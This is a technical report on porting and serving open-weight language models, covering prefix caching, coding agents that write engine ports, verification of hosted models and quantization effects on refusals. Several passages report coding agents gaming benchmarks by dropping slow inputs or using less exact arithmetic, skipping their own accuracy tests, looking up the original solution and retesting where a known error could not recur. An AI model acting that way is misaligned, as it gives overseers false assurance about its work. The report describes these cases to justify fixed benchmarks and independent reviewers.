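Suppose a company puts the same 4,000 tokens of instructions before every customer's question. The first customer asks a 200-token question, so prompt A has 4,200 tokens. The second asks a 150-token question, so prompt B has 4,150. Assume a physical block covers 4,096 tokens.

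If vLLM can only match whole blocks, it compares the first 4,096 tokens of each prompt, which are the 4,000 tokens of instructions and the first 96 tokens of the customer's question. The questions differ, so the blocks don't match, and vLLM has to process all 4,150 tokens of prompt B.

With a prefix-match unit of 128, vLLM can compare the prompts at much shorter intervals. The last match comes after 31 units, or 3,968 tokens. If vLLM paused there while reading prompt A and saved the KDA state, it can copy that state for prompt B and continue from token 3,969. It then has to process only the last 32 tokens of the instructions and the 150 tokens of the new question, 182 in total. vLLM uses a copy because processing prompt B will overwrite the state, and later prompts may need the original.

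The full-attention layers could have reused all 4,000 shared entries, but the engine has to restart every layer from the same token, so it does not reuse the last 32.

The example assumes that vLLM saved a state at token 3,968, but when vLLM reads prompt A, it has no information about where the shared text ends. Saving states everywhere would take too much memory, and Abdelfattah Lab's *Rethinking Prefix Caching for Hybrid LLMs* points out that most of them would rarely be reused. vLLM therefore follows several rules about which states to keep.

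It always keeps the state at the end of a prompt. That works well in a conversation, because the next request usually starts by repeating the previous prompt. But it doesn't help with prompt B, because the state at the end of prompt A already includes the first customer's question.

Operators can also have vLLM save a state at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. For the 100,000-token prompt, this would produce three snapshots totaling about 160 megabytes, but the engine may have to reprocess up to 32,000 tokens between the last snapshot and the end of the shared text.

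Another rule, from a research system called Marconi, is to save a state only after the same text has appeared twice. When prompt B arrives, vLLM finds ordinary cache entries for the instructions but no matching KDA state, so it has to process the whole prompt. Because the matching entries indicate that the instructions are shared, vLLM also saves a state near the end of them. From the third customer on, it can reuse that state and skip processing 3,968 tokens.

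SGLang uses a similar idea, but stores prompts in a tree that branches where they begin to differ. When a new prompt leaves an existing branch, SGLang goes back to the nearest saved state, processes the tokens up to the fork and saves a new state there. In August 2026, LMSYS described a version of this tree with separate reuse rules for full attention, sliding-window attention and recurrent layers. K3 uses the rules for full attention and recurrent layers, DeepSeek-V4 uses those for full attention and sliding-window attention, and Thinking Machines' Inkling uses all three.

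A later model that combines these layers in a new way should therefore be much easier to add. But developers keep changing the layers too. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which vLLM also supported on day zero, kept K3's KDA layers but added sparse attention, which uses only selected parts of the earlier text.

### Choosing a route

If the engine already supports a model's architecture, operators should use that support and focus on speed. If the architecture is new but built from familiar layers, they should start with an automatic method. The Transformers backend is the natural choice for models with full or sliding-window attention, and AutoDeploy is worth trying on NVIDIA chips if the model also has Mamba2 or DeltaNet layers. Either way, operators have to check the model's output before relying on it.

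Expected traffic then determines whether a hand-written port is worth the effort. If the automatic version is 5% slower, a host that could serve its traffic on 1,000 chips with a hand-written port would need about 50 more without one. Avoiding that expense could easily pay for several weeks of engineering, even if coding agents do part of the work. A company that uses eight chips would save less than half a chip and should probably keep the automatic version.

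If the model has a new kind of layer or cache, somebody has to write the engine code for it by hand, even if the model gets little traffic. A host that expects many customers on the first day should help write that code or work with the engine team before launch, while one that expects only a few can wait until the engine publicly supports the model.

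## Using coding agents to write the port

A coding agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by reading files, editing code and running commands. If agents could write ports reliably, a small engine team could support more models on release day, and models with few users would be worth porting. In 2026, four research groups tested agents on porting or closely related work. The agents often produced working code within hours, but they also wrote many patches (sets of code changes) that passed most of their tests and then failed on a running server.

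### How developers organise the work

SGLang's developers used to rely on individual memory for jobs such as launching an unusual model or tracing a crash on the chip. LMSYS's *Agent-Assisted SGLang Development*, published in July 2026, explains how they turned this knowledge into skills, files of instructions that an agent reads before a particular kind of task. A skill covers when to use it, what to check first, which commands to run, how to judge the results and what evidence to hand over. It also contains hard stops. For example, an agent measuring SGLang's own code for an image model must discard the measurement if the log shows that the engine fell back to another library.

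For demanding jobs, two agents work in rounds:

1. An agent turns a rough request into a plan with tests and acceptance criteria.
2. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs a fixed benchmark, changes the code, repeats the benchmark on the same kind of chip and writes a summary.
3. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, checks the summary, the evidence and the state of the code. Claude Code can't end the loop just by reporting that the task is complete.
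4. A developer reviews the result and decides whether it belongs in SGLang.

Developers have to set the benchmark in advance because an agent can otherwise improve its score by changing the test. For example, it might leave out input sizes on which the new code is slower, or use faster, less exact arithmetic for the new version only. The developers also use a cheaper setup where one agent checks its own work, but LMSYS warns that this agent may drift from its goal or stop too early.

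Most of LMSYS's examples are about making supported models faster. The only skill it lists for adding a model is for diffusion models, which generate images and video. The examples still give a good reason to test the whole model. In one case, agents made a single operation in a video model about twice as fast, but this sped up the complete request by only 2%.

NVIDIA's AutoDeploy compiler automates much of a port, but the company's procedure for adding a model still has a coding agent write a model file. The agent first lists the model family, so one file and one set of tests can cover every size with the same architecture. It then studies the configuration and the Hugging Face code. A second agent reviews the finished files line by line, with instructions to be adversarial and ignore the first agent's account of its work. This reviewer can read and search files but can't run anything, so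 it is better suited to finding missing pieces than faults that appear only on a live server. A related procedure, *ad-accuracy-debug*, is for models that score well below a reference for no known reason.

### Twelve ports to phone engines

Of the four experiments, the one by Huang and colleagues most resembles a launch. Their system, EngineAgent, does much of its work before a new model arrives. Agents index each engine's code, sorting it into nine layers, from the chat template down to the kernels for each chip, and recording how the layers depend on one another. They also write skills for building, installing and debugging the engine on a real phone, and test these with a model the engine already supports, so that if a new port fails, the test procedure is unlikely to be the cause.

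This preparation cost an average of $3.23 per engine in model fees. Keeping it up to date through five successive updates to MNN cost about seven cents per update.

EngineAgent then ports a new model as follows:

1. A builder agent compares the model with those the engine already supports, and uses the index to work out which layers need changes.
2. It changes one layer at a time and tests each change. A debugger agent helps when it gets stuck.
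3. A separate auditor agent runs its own tests on each layer and sends the builder the earliest failure.
4. Once every layer passes, the auditor runs the whole model on the phone.
5. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, compares the port's logits with those of the PyTorch reference. It rejects the port if the difference exceeds a fixed tolerance.

The researchers tested coding agents on Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma4-E2B-it and MiniCPM-V 4.6, the three small models whose support delays they had measured. The agents tried to port each model to MNN on a CPU, llama.cpp and MLC-LLM on GPUs, and ExecuTorch on an NPU. If an engine already supported a model on that kind of processor, the researchers gave the agents the engine's code from just before that support was added and blocked access to later versions. Each run was limited to five hours.

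| Model behind the agents | System | Ports completed | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-Agent | 0 of 12 | 4.85 hours | $2.11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | OpenCode | 1 of 12 | 4.78 hours | $2.28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | OpenCode with extra code-search and debugging tools | 1 of 12 | 4.91 hours | $2.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | EngineAgent | 9 of 12 | 3.82 hours | $1.53 |
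| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 4 of 12 | 4.82 hours | $14.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | EngineAgent | 9 of 12 | 4.16 hours | $11.29 |

Including failed attempts, each completed port cost about $2 with EngineAgent using DeepSeek's model and about $45 with Codex. EngineAgent completed nine ports with each model, so the preparation seems to have mattered more than the choice of model. Without the index, EngineAgent completed three ports instead of nine, and the average number of exploratory steps rose from 42 to 271. Without the skills, it completed five, and build and debugging failures rose from 11 to 83.

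The port of Qwen3.5-2B to llama.cpp's GPU code shows how the skills helped. The model needed a new kernel for linear attention. Codex and both versions of OpenCode wrote one, but they tested only the complete model and couldn't find the mistakes in the kernel. EngineAgent tested the kernel separately on the phone and finished the port in about four and a half hours.

Porting MiniCPM-V 4.6 to ExecuTorch was difficult because preparing the model for the NPU takes a long time. The other agents worked by trial and error and ran out of time. EngineAgent used the index to find the code that needed changing, exported the model within two attempts and completed the port.

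The comparison covers only twelve tasks, and all three models are small enough to run on a phone. The final check doesn't measure speed, so a port could pass and still be too slow to use. But the other agents didn't do worse simply because they gave up early. The researchers restarted them, or set Codex to continue, until the port passed or time ran out. Despite its limits, the comparison is fairly good evidence that agents port models much better when they start with a map of the engine and a working test procedure.

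### Fifty-three changes to SGLang

*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a wider range of engineering work. Its 53 tasks came from changes that SGLang had accepted since December 2025. The median human solution changed 553 lines in seven files. For each task, an agent received the code from before the change and a description of what was wanted, typically about 200 words, and had up to 210 minutes to write a patch. Hidden tests then checked that the patch produced the new behaviour and hadn't broken anything else.

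The agents had no web access except to model files on Hugging Face. This restriction was necessary because, in a trial without it at one effort setting, at least one of three models retrieved the original change, or a file that the change had modified, in 32% of the tasks.

The researchers tried 11 models three times each. Claude Opus 5 ($17.40 per attempt) and GPT-5.6 Sol ($12.26) shared the best average score, 75%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 64% at $0.95 per attempt. Extra attempts helped the two best models only a little. Opus 5 solved 81% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83%.

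These scores don't measure the share of ordinary SGLang work that agents can do. The researchers left out 28 candidate tasks that agents had solved too often and 13 that no agent had solved. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of SGLang's later code in training.

#### Patches that failed on a live server

For 19 of the tasks, the hidden tests included end-to-end tests, which started a server with real weights and sent it requests. On these tasks, 45.9% of the patches passed every test. When Williams and colleagues rescored the same patches without the end-to-end tests, 69.4% passed. About a third of the patches that passed all the other tests therefore failed at least one end-to-end test.

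Removing tests of any kind can only raise a pass rate, so as a control, the researchers compared removing 38 end-to-end tests with removing 38 other tests on 12 of the tasks. Removing the end-to-end tests changed an average of 16.1 of 396 patches from fail to pass, compared with 8.0 for the other tests. The end-to-end tests therefore caught about twice as many failures that no remaining test caught. But the difference was only about two percentage points of the pass rate, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 4.3 points. The control is also a weak test of the full effect, because it left many end-to-end tests in place.

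Supporting models and backends was the hardest of the benchmark's six kinds of work. Across the 11 models tested, the average pass rate on these 12 tasks was 42.9%, compared with 74.6% for kernels, quantization and performance. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 72%, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed half the time.

The category includes changes that aren't ports, such as adding a new way to score text. Three of its tasks are clearly about getting a new model family to run. Each had 33 attempts, three by each model:

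| Model family | Passed every test | Failed only end-to-end tests | Failed other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemma 4, 26-billion-weight version | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| SDAR | 10 | 17 | 6 |
| Total | 35 | 49 | 15 |

A maintainer who accepted every port that passed the other tests would have accepted 84 of the 99, including 49 faulty ones. These totals include the weaker models, and the tasks had only ten other tests between them. But such a shortage is typical of porting, because engineers can check many parts of a port only by loading the real weights. For Gemma 4, the end-to-end tests checked that the server could load the official checkpoint, send each token to the right eight of 128 experts, answer requests with text and images, and return a batch of answers in the right order.

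Agents also had more trouble with code that has to work across several requests. Among tasks that ran on a GPU, the average pass rate was 20.8 percentage points lower when the tests required the engine to preserve state between operations, and 29 points lower when the tests required it to coordinate overlapping operations, though only six tasks had the latter requirement. A modern port must do both, since servers reuse cached text and handle many users at once.

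The choice of agent software made less difference here than in the phone experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.5% with a simple program that offered only a command line and 73.6% with Codex. Opus 5 also scored 75.5% with the simple program, and 69.8% with Claude Code. But all three tools are general-purpose, and none came with a prepared index of SGLang.

### Building a server for one model

A host that needs only one model could also have agents write a complete server for it, instead of adding the model to a general engine. *VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) first described a system for this in May. The user supplies the weights, a slow but correct reference implementation, an accuracy test and a benchmark. One agent plans the next improvement and another writes it. A third agent checks accuracy and looks for cheating, such as stored answers to the test questions, and a fourth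 measures speed.

After 60 rounds and 25 hours of work, the agents' server matched vLLM's throughput and exceeded SGLang's by 5% when running Llama-3.1-8B on one H100 chip. This tested whether agents could reproduce known techniques, because standard engines handle Llama's architecture very well and the agents had a library of skills based on those engines' code.

The agents did better where a standard engine was a poor fit. One workload used Olmo-Hybrid-7B, which mixes ordinary and recurrent attention, and gave every request the same 32,000-token prefix. vLLM's rules for saving the recurrent state never produced a copy that later requests could use, so vLLM processed the prefix again each time. The agents could find out in advance where the prefix ended, and had their server save the state there. Their server failed the accuracy test in the first six rounds but later reached 3.45 times vLLM's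 throughput. It would probably lose much of this advantage on a workload without a predictable prefix.

Another test was a real port to an unsupported chip. SGLang couldn't run the 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5 on four AMD MI300A chips because none of its kernels could use the model's 4-bit weights there. Kamahori and colleagues first had VibeServe's agents repair SGLang. The agents wrote a replacement kernel, cut the loading time from about an hour to four minutes and then tuned the engine until it delivered 961 tokens per second within the response-time limits. The agents' own server delivered 2,242 tokens per second, 2.33 times as many. In a fairer comparison, with 105 hours of agent time for each project, it delivered 1.37 times as many.

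The experiment also supports using a separate reviewer. When a single agent did everything for the Llama server, it repeatedly skipped its own accuracy tests and reached only 617 tokens per second in 35 hours, compared with about 10,000 for the full system. Without the library of skills, the agents did not get past 1,100.

#### Results with newer models

*ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents built on 11 models write servers for three combinations of model and chips. The agents started with a minimal server and had eight hours. The researchers then tested each server by replaying recorded coding sessions, which contain long conversations, repeated text and parallel subtasks. The score is the value of the tokens delivered within the latency targets, divided by the cost of the GPU time. A server that delivered $3.65 worth of tokens for $0.83 would score 4.40.

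Of the 33 runs, 22 produced a server that passed verification, and 13 beat the better of vLLM and SGLang. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra beat it on all three combinations. The best servers scored 4.87, 2.71 and 1.80 times as high as the strongest standard engine. But the agents could adapt everything to one kind of workload, so these ratios don't mean they wrote a better general engine.

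The experiment included some of the newest models in any of the four studies, alongside their immediate predecessors:

| Served model and chips | Best standard engine | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, one L40 | 0.61 | 1.15 | 2.47 | 0.55 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, two L40s | 1.62 | 1.16 | 4.40 | 1.11 | 2.84 |
| Qwen3.8 27B in 4-bit form, two L40s | 1.47 | 0.62 | 2.64 | 0.26 | 0.98 |

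Opus 5 shared first place on the SGLang tasks, but Opus 5.5 scored at least twice as much as Opus 5 on every combination here. Each figure comes from a single reported run, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, the 75% record on the SGLang tasks probably understates what the best agents can do now. It is harder to say whether newer models have also closed the gap on live servers, because nobody has published SGLang results for them.

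All 18 runs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI produced servers that passed verification. The 11 failures were all in runs with the other five models. The verification was broad but not very sensitive to small losses of accuracy. It included 20 held-out questions, and a server could pass with two fewer correct answers than a plain implementation of the same model.

Many of the failed servers had passed the agents' own short tests. An agent using Qwen3.8-Max changed its server's rules for admitting requests, then tested the server with a short prompt and a replay of 11 requests. Under the new rules, prompts in a certain range of lengths could never start, and the final test stopped at a prompt of about 315,000 tokens. A server written with Kimi K3 crashed when it stored the same text prefix a second time. The agent had seen this error during development, but it fixed a different fault,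 then retested on a freshly started engine, where the error couldn't occur.

Opus 5.5 handled a similar risk much better. It made the cache too small to force its server to interrupt requests and restore them later. This exposed invalid answers caused by unused memory, and the agent fixed the fault. Zhong and colleagues found that the server failed all three repeats of this stress test without the fix and passed all three with it. However, only five of the 33 runs have a record of the agent checking whether its final server stopped generating normally under load or with a long text.

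### How much of the porting delay agents can remove

In the experiments, EngineAgent completed most of its ports in less than five hours each, including a port of MiniCPM-V 4.6 to ExecuTorch that the engine's own developers hadn't completed in six months. The developers' delay may have had more to do with priorities than with difficulty, but cheap agents also help get low-priority ports done. They are probably most useful for engines with few contributors and models that few people have asked for.

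There is much less evidence for a launch like Kimi K3's. The phone ports were for small models, the SGLang tasks used at most one GPU, and the tests of complete servers used one to four chips in a single machine. Williams and colleagues rejected 14 candidate tasks because they needed different hardware, such as newer chips or several GPUs. The experiments barely tested communication between chips, which mattered most in tuning K3.

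Agents also have less to work from when a model is new. In Hugging Face's *Teaching a coding agent to deploy production endpoints on Amazon SageMaker*, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 did worse at deploying newer models. The test involved setting up a cloud service rather than porting a model, but porting presents the same difficulty. Using an agent doesn't remove the need for early access, because the agent needs the checkpoint and a correct reference implementation to compare its work with.

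A model that nobody has served before also has no ready-made tests. Williams and colleagues took or adapted 88% of their end-to-end tests from SGLang's own code, but on a real launch the engine team has to write tests for the new model's features while still learning how they work. If the agent that writes the port also writes the tests, the same misunderstanding may end up in both. An independent reference, such as the logits in the phone experiment, reduces that risk.

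Using coding agents shifts the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing it. In LMSYS's words, "Review matters more than before", because agents produce more pull requests and more plausible mistakes. A maintainer has to consider number formats, how the model is split across chips, fallback code and the public interface, and then decide whether the project can maintain the patch for years. None of the four experiments measured how easy the agents' code was to maintain.

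Engine teams should therefore run the live-server tests before a person reads the patch. This uses some chip time, but it would have spared reviewers the 49 ports that failed only those tests. Reviewers could then concentrate on the design and on whether the tests cover enough. If a team gets the checkpoint a week or two before release and agents save several days of coding, it can use those days to test the port on more chips and with longer conversations. It could instead use them to take on another model, but then the first would get no more testing than before.

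## Checking that the served model behaves like the released one

A port can load the right weights and answer fluently, yet still behave differently from the developer's own copy. Engine teams and hosts can look for such differences with five kinds of check. Comparing logits is a sensible first check because it points most directly to a cause.

### Comparing logits with a reference

The tester feeds the same fixed text to the port and to a reference implementation, then compares the logits at every position. The reference is usually the model's Transformers code, which *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) also uses as the baseline in its comparison of five engines. Because neither program generates its own next token, an early difference in logits can't cause them to process different text later.

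Comparing the served model's finished answers with the released model's would cause many false alarms. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, made 8-bit copies of three small chat models and had every version always take the highest-scoring token. The copies assigned almost the same likelihood to a reference text as the originals, but only 8%, 35% and 7% of their replies matched token for token, because a tiny rounding difference can change one early word and everything after it.

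Logits rarely match exactly either, because different kernels round differently, so the tester has to choose a tolerance. The check also covers only the step from tokens to scores, so it misses mistakes in the chat template, the choice of the next token and the parser.

### Accuracy tests

Next, the tester runs benchmark questions and compares the score with the developer's. Moonshot AI publishes a set of such tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, for companies that host its models. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives the reference scores for Kimi K2.6, including 91.0 on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, and 98.4 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. OCRBench takes five minutes and exposes a broken image pipeline. AIME needs long answers, which can reveal cache faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. The full set took about 15 hours on two eight-chip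 servers, so a host that gets the weights on release day can't finish it before launching that morning.

Before running any benchmark, the verifier checks the host's settings. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes how the verifier sends forbidden values, such as a different temperature (which controls how random the output is), and checks that the host rejects them. Moonshot added this step after tracing many odd benchmark scores to wrong settings.

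Accuracy tests are noisy. If a model answers 85% of 200 questions correctly, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so two servers with no faults can easily score several points apart. Moonshot reduces the noise on AIME by averaging 32 attempts. Accuracy tests can also miss a serving fault, because the model may recover partway through an answer and still get the question right.

### Chat template and tool calls

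Kimi K2's trouble with tool calls on vLLM shows how much a template error can matter. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls in response to 4,000 test requests, all of them valid. vLLM, running the published weights, made 248, of which 218 were valid. There were three causes:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to start its reply. As a security measure, vLLM passes a template only the settings that the template function names explicitly, and Kimi's function didn't name this one. The model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.
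- vLLM turned empty messages into lists. The template expected ordinary text, so it printed the list's code into the prompt.
- vLLM's parser discarded a call if its identifier had a slightly wrong form, such as "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2".

After the fixes, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid calls. More than 300 others still failed validation, some because the model called a tool that the current request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent, so a host with the right weights and a correct template still couldn't fully reproduce Moonshot's service.

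A tester can find template errors by comparing the server's token numbers with those from the developer's own template. For tool calls, EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* replays Moonshot's test prompts and compares a host's responses with the official ones. The comparison has to cover how often the model calls a tool as well as whether each call is valid. In the November 2025 results in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, all 1,703 of Fireworks' calls were valid, but Moonshot's standard service made 1,958. Moonshot's faster "Turbo" service made 1,984, close to the standard service's total, which suggests that chance explains only a small part of Fireworks' shortfall.

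These checks still miss a well-formed call with the wrong content, such as a weather request for Lisbon instead of Lima.

### Long prompts and many simultaneous requests

Some faults appear only when a server is busy or its cache is nearly full. In the SGLang experiment with coding agents, about a third of the patches that had passed every other test failed on a running server. To find such faults, a tester can send a set of prompts one at a time, send them again among hundreds of other requests, and compare the results. The set should include prompts close to the context limit and prompts that begin with the same long text.

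The tester should repeat this on each set-up that customers will use. Before Kimi K3's release, for example, vLLM checked that its fast code for the model's experts gave correct results on 16 chips at once. Faults in large set-ups can last for months. In late July 2026, three months after DeepSeek-V4-Pro's release, NVIDIA's pre-release *TensorRT-LLM v1.3.0rc23* listed a known problem that could make the model hang on GB300 chips with prefill and decode separated.

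No team can test every combination of prompt length, batch size, chip and number format, so a load test can find faults but can't show that none remain.

### Do two hosts serve the same model?

Customers usually see only the text a host returns, but they can use it to compare two hosts. The simplest method is to choose a prompt with a short, unpredictable answer, such as "Reply with heads or tails", and send it many times to both hosts at the same temperature. If the hosts serve the same model in the same way, "heads" should appear about equally often in both sets of answers.

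Let *a* and *b* be the two observed shares of "heads", *m* their average, and *n* the number of requests to each host. The test statistic is

z = (a − b) / √(2m(1 − m) / n)

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is evidence of a difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. To have an 80% chance of detecting true shares of *p* and *q*, the tester needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

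requests to each host. If one model says "heads" 50% of the time and the other 40%, that comes to 385 requests per host, or 770 in all. For 50% and 45%, it is about 1,560 per host.

A dishonest host could make the test much harder by sending only a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model. In the first example, the share of "heads" would fall from 50% to 49%, and the tester would need more than 39,000 requests per host.

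Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a more efficient test for this problem. It requires the weights of the advertised model, and works as follows:

1. The tester sends 200 different prompts to the host and runs the advertised model over the replies to measure how surprising each reply is.
2. The tester chooses the temperature that best fits the whole batch. This allows for a host that uses slightly different settings.
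3. The tester counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected.
4. The host fails if the count is higher than honest versions of the model normally produce.

At 200 requests, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It was least reliable when Qwen3.6-27B was substituted for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. With short replies from one host, it detected this substitution 33% of the time at 200 requests and 62% at 400. With long replies from the developer's own platform, it almost never detected it.

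Mei and colleagues also recalibrated two older tests, including the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), to allow for the same legitimate differences in settings. With 200 requests, neither test could detect a 10% substitution in the short-reply experiments.

### How much hosts differ

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how faithfully hosts serve open-weight models. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own service, using repeated one-token answers to 12 prompts. Its measure of difference is zero for identical output. DeepSeek's service scored −0.0007 against itself, while the hosts scored from 0.12 (DeepInfra) to 0.57 (Aliyun), and all six differences were statistically significant. Mei and colleagues tested 26 ordinary hosts of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and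 no host failed more than 7% of its audits.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each test defines a difference. Wu and colleagues looked for any departure from the official service, whereas Mei and colleagues looked for replies that honest changes in settings couldn't explain. Hosts often change the model's output, but such changes are weak evidence that they secretly swap in a different model.

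Mei and colleagues' tolerance also has a drawback. They counted some 4-bit versions as honest, and hosts that advertised 4-bit weights passed nearly all the audits with short replies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that a switch to 4 bits can be detected from text alone, but only with some models and prompts. An added system prompt (text placed before the user's messages) was much easier to detect in Mei and colleagues' test. One host that openly adds its own failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

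It is unclear how much these differences matter to users. Wu and colleagues found little connection between a host's deviation and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on long computer tasks, DigitalOcean's pass rate fell from 82.6% on the quarter of tasks with the least model output to 13.6% on the quarter with the most. DigitalOcean also had the largest occasional deviations, which might be more harmful over a long task. But longer tasks are often harder, and timeouts may also have lowered the pass rate.

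Other differences are easier to notice. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured hosts in the last quarter of 2025 through their own company's routing service. Some hosts accepted much shorter prompts than others for the same model. Less than 0.3% of requests got slow responses at some hosts, compared with nearly 5% at others. When a request failed, some hosts reported success and returned an empty answer.

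Moonshot's verifier puts some pressure on hosts to fix such problems. The company promised a public leaderboard and gives hosts early access to models so they can run the tests before launch. But Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades. Wu and colleagues also point out that a host could recognise the requests in a public test and send only those to the proper model.

### DeepSeek-V4 on NVIDIA's Dynamo

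Engine teams can save time before a launch by postponing some of these checks. NVIDIA does this with Dynamo, its free platform for running engines such as vLLM across many machines. It often publishes an early-access image for a new model before a stable version of Dynamo can run it. *Model Early Access Builds* warns that these images skip quality-assurance validation, may contain bugs and receive no patches, and recommends stable versions for production.

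DeepSeek (2026) released DeepSeek-V4 on 24 April 2026, as a preview with open weights. NVIDIA's first image followed the next day, but stable support took much longer:

| Date (2026) | Days after release | NVIDIA's release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | 1 | Early-access image with SGLang, for B200 chips only |
| 1 May | 7 | Second image, with vLLM and SGLang |
| 9 May | 15 | Third image, for B200 and GB200 chips |
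| 2 June | 39 | Dynamo 1.2.0, the first stable version with instructions for V4 |
| 6 June | 43 | Early-access image with TensorRT-LLM |
| 20 July | 87 | Dynamo 1.3.0, with V4 on the standard TensorRT-LLM image |

The wait for a stable version depended on the engine. According to NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.2.0* (2026), that version ran V4 directly on vLLM, but SGLang users still needed a preview image from the SGLang project. The release also added a parser for V4's tool calls and fixed a bug that made Dynamo misread part of the model's cache. Hosts that used the April image may have had neither the parser nor the fix.

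NVIDIA may have had little time to prepare. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* (2026) repeats a report that DeepSeek gave NVIDIA and AMD no early access. Publishing an untested image the next day was reasonable for customers who wanted to experiment, but a host that sold access through it had to do the missing tests itself and move to a new image whenever it needed a fix. NVIDIA hasn't published a count of the faults in these images, so it is hard to tell how much riskier they were than the stable version, which had 11 known issues.

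### Three faults in Claude

Checks before launch can't catch faults that a later update introduces. In August 2025, three such faults affected Anthropic's Claude models, some of which had been in service for months. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the causes and dates:

| Fault | Cause | Share of traffic | Start | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | A routing error sent short prompts to servers set up for million-token contexts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August | Corrected routing from 4 September |
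| Stray Thai or Chinese characters, or errors in code | Wrong configuration on servers with Google's TPU chips | Not published | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September |
| Likely tokens disappeared | New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug | Not published | 25–26 August | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault affected more people than one would expect from the percentages. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too.

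The history of the compiler bug went back further, to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers added a workaround because the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, which made a fast method for finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong results with certain batch sizes. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method that was slightly slower.

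Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month, about three weeks after the first fault began. Its benchmarks, spot checks and trials with small groups of users had all missed the problems. Anthropic blamed noisy tests and Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers customers use.

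### Quantization and refusals

A safety test result holds only for the combination of weights, number format, chat template and safeguards that the testers used. A host can change any of these, and one serving open weights can leave out the developer's filters altogether. Researchers have most closely studied how quantization affects refusals, and have found large changes in some quantized versions and almost none in others.

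Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about seven billion weights. In nine combinations, text quality held up or improved, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A host that checked only text quality would probably have approved these nine. Seven of them were among the 11 versions made with AWQ and GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. By contrast, llama.cpp's 5-, 6- and 8-bit formats and its 4-bit Q4_K_M format changed refusal rates by less than three points.

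Kaya's experiment, on three models with three to four billion weights, helps explain why results vary so much. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. In the other, the model answered jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals. The table shows how much more or less often the 4-bit version complied than the original, in percentage points:

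| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already begun | **+6.2** | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | **−10.3** | +3.8 |

Only the two figures in bold were statistically significant, and one is an increase while the other is a decrease. The Qwen figure comes from an AI judge and may be too low. When Kaya labelled a sample by hand, the estimated increase was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. Llama's lower compliance was only partly an improvement, because the 4-bit version also more often refused harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks.

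Kaya then changed the original weights by random amounts of the same overall size as the rounding errors, which on average had almost no effect on compliance. When Kaya instead added half of the real rounding error to Llama's weights, compliance fell by 5.8 points, though the likelihood test result barely changed. The pattern of the rounding errors therefore mattered more than their size. Hosts can't infer the effect on refusals from the number of bits or a general accuracy score, so they have to test the exact files they plan to serve.

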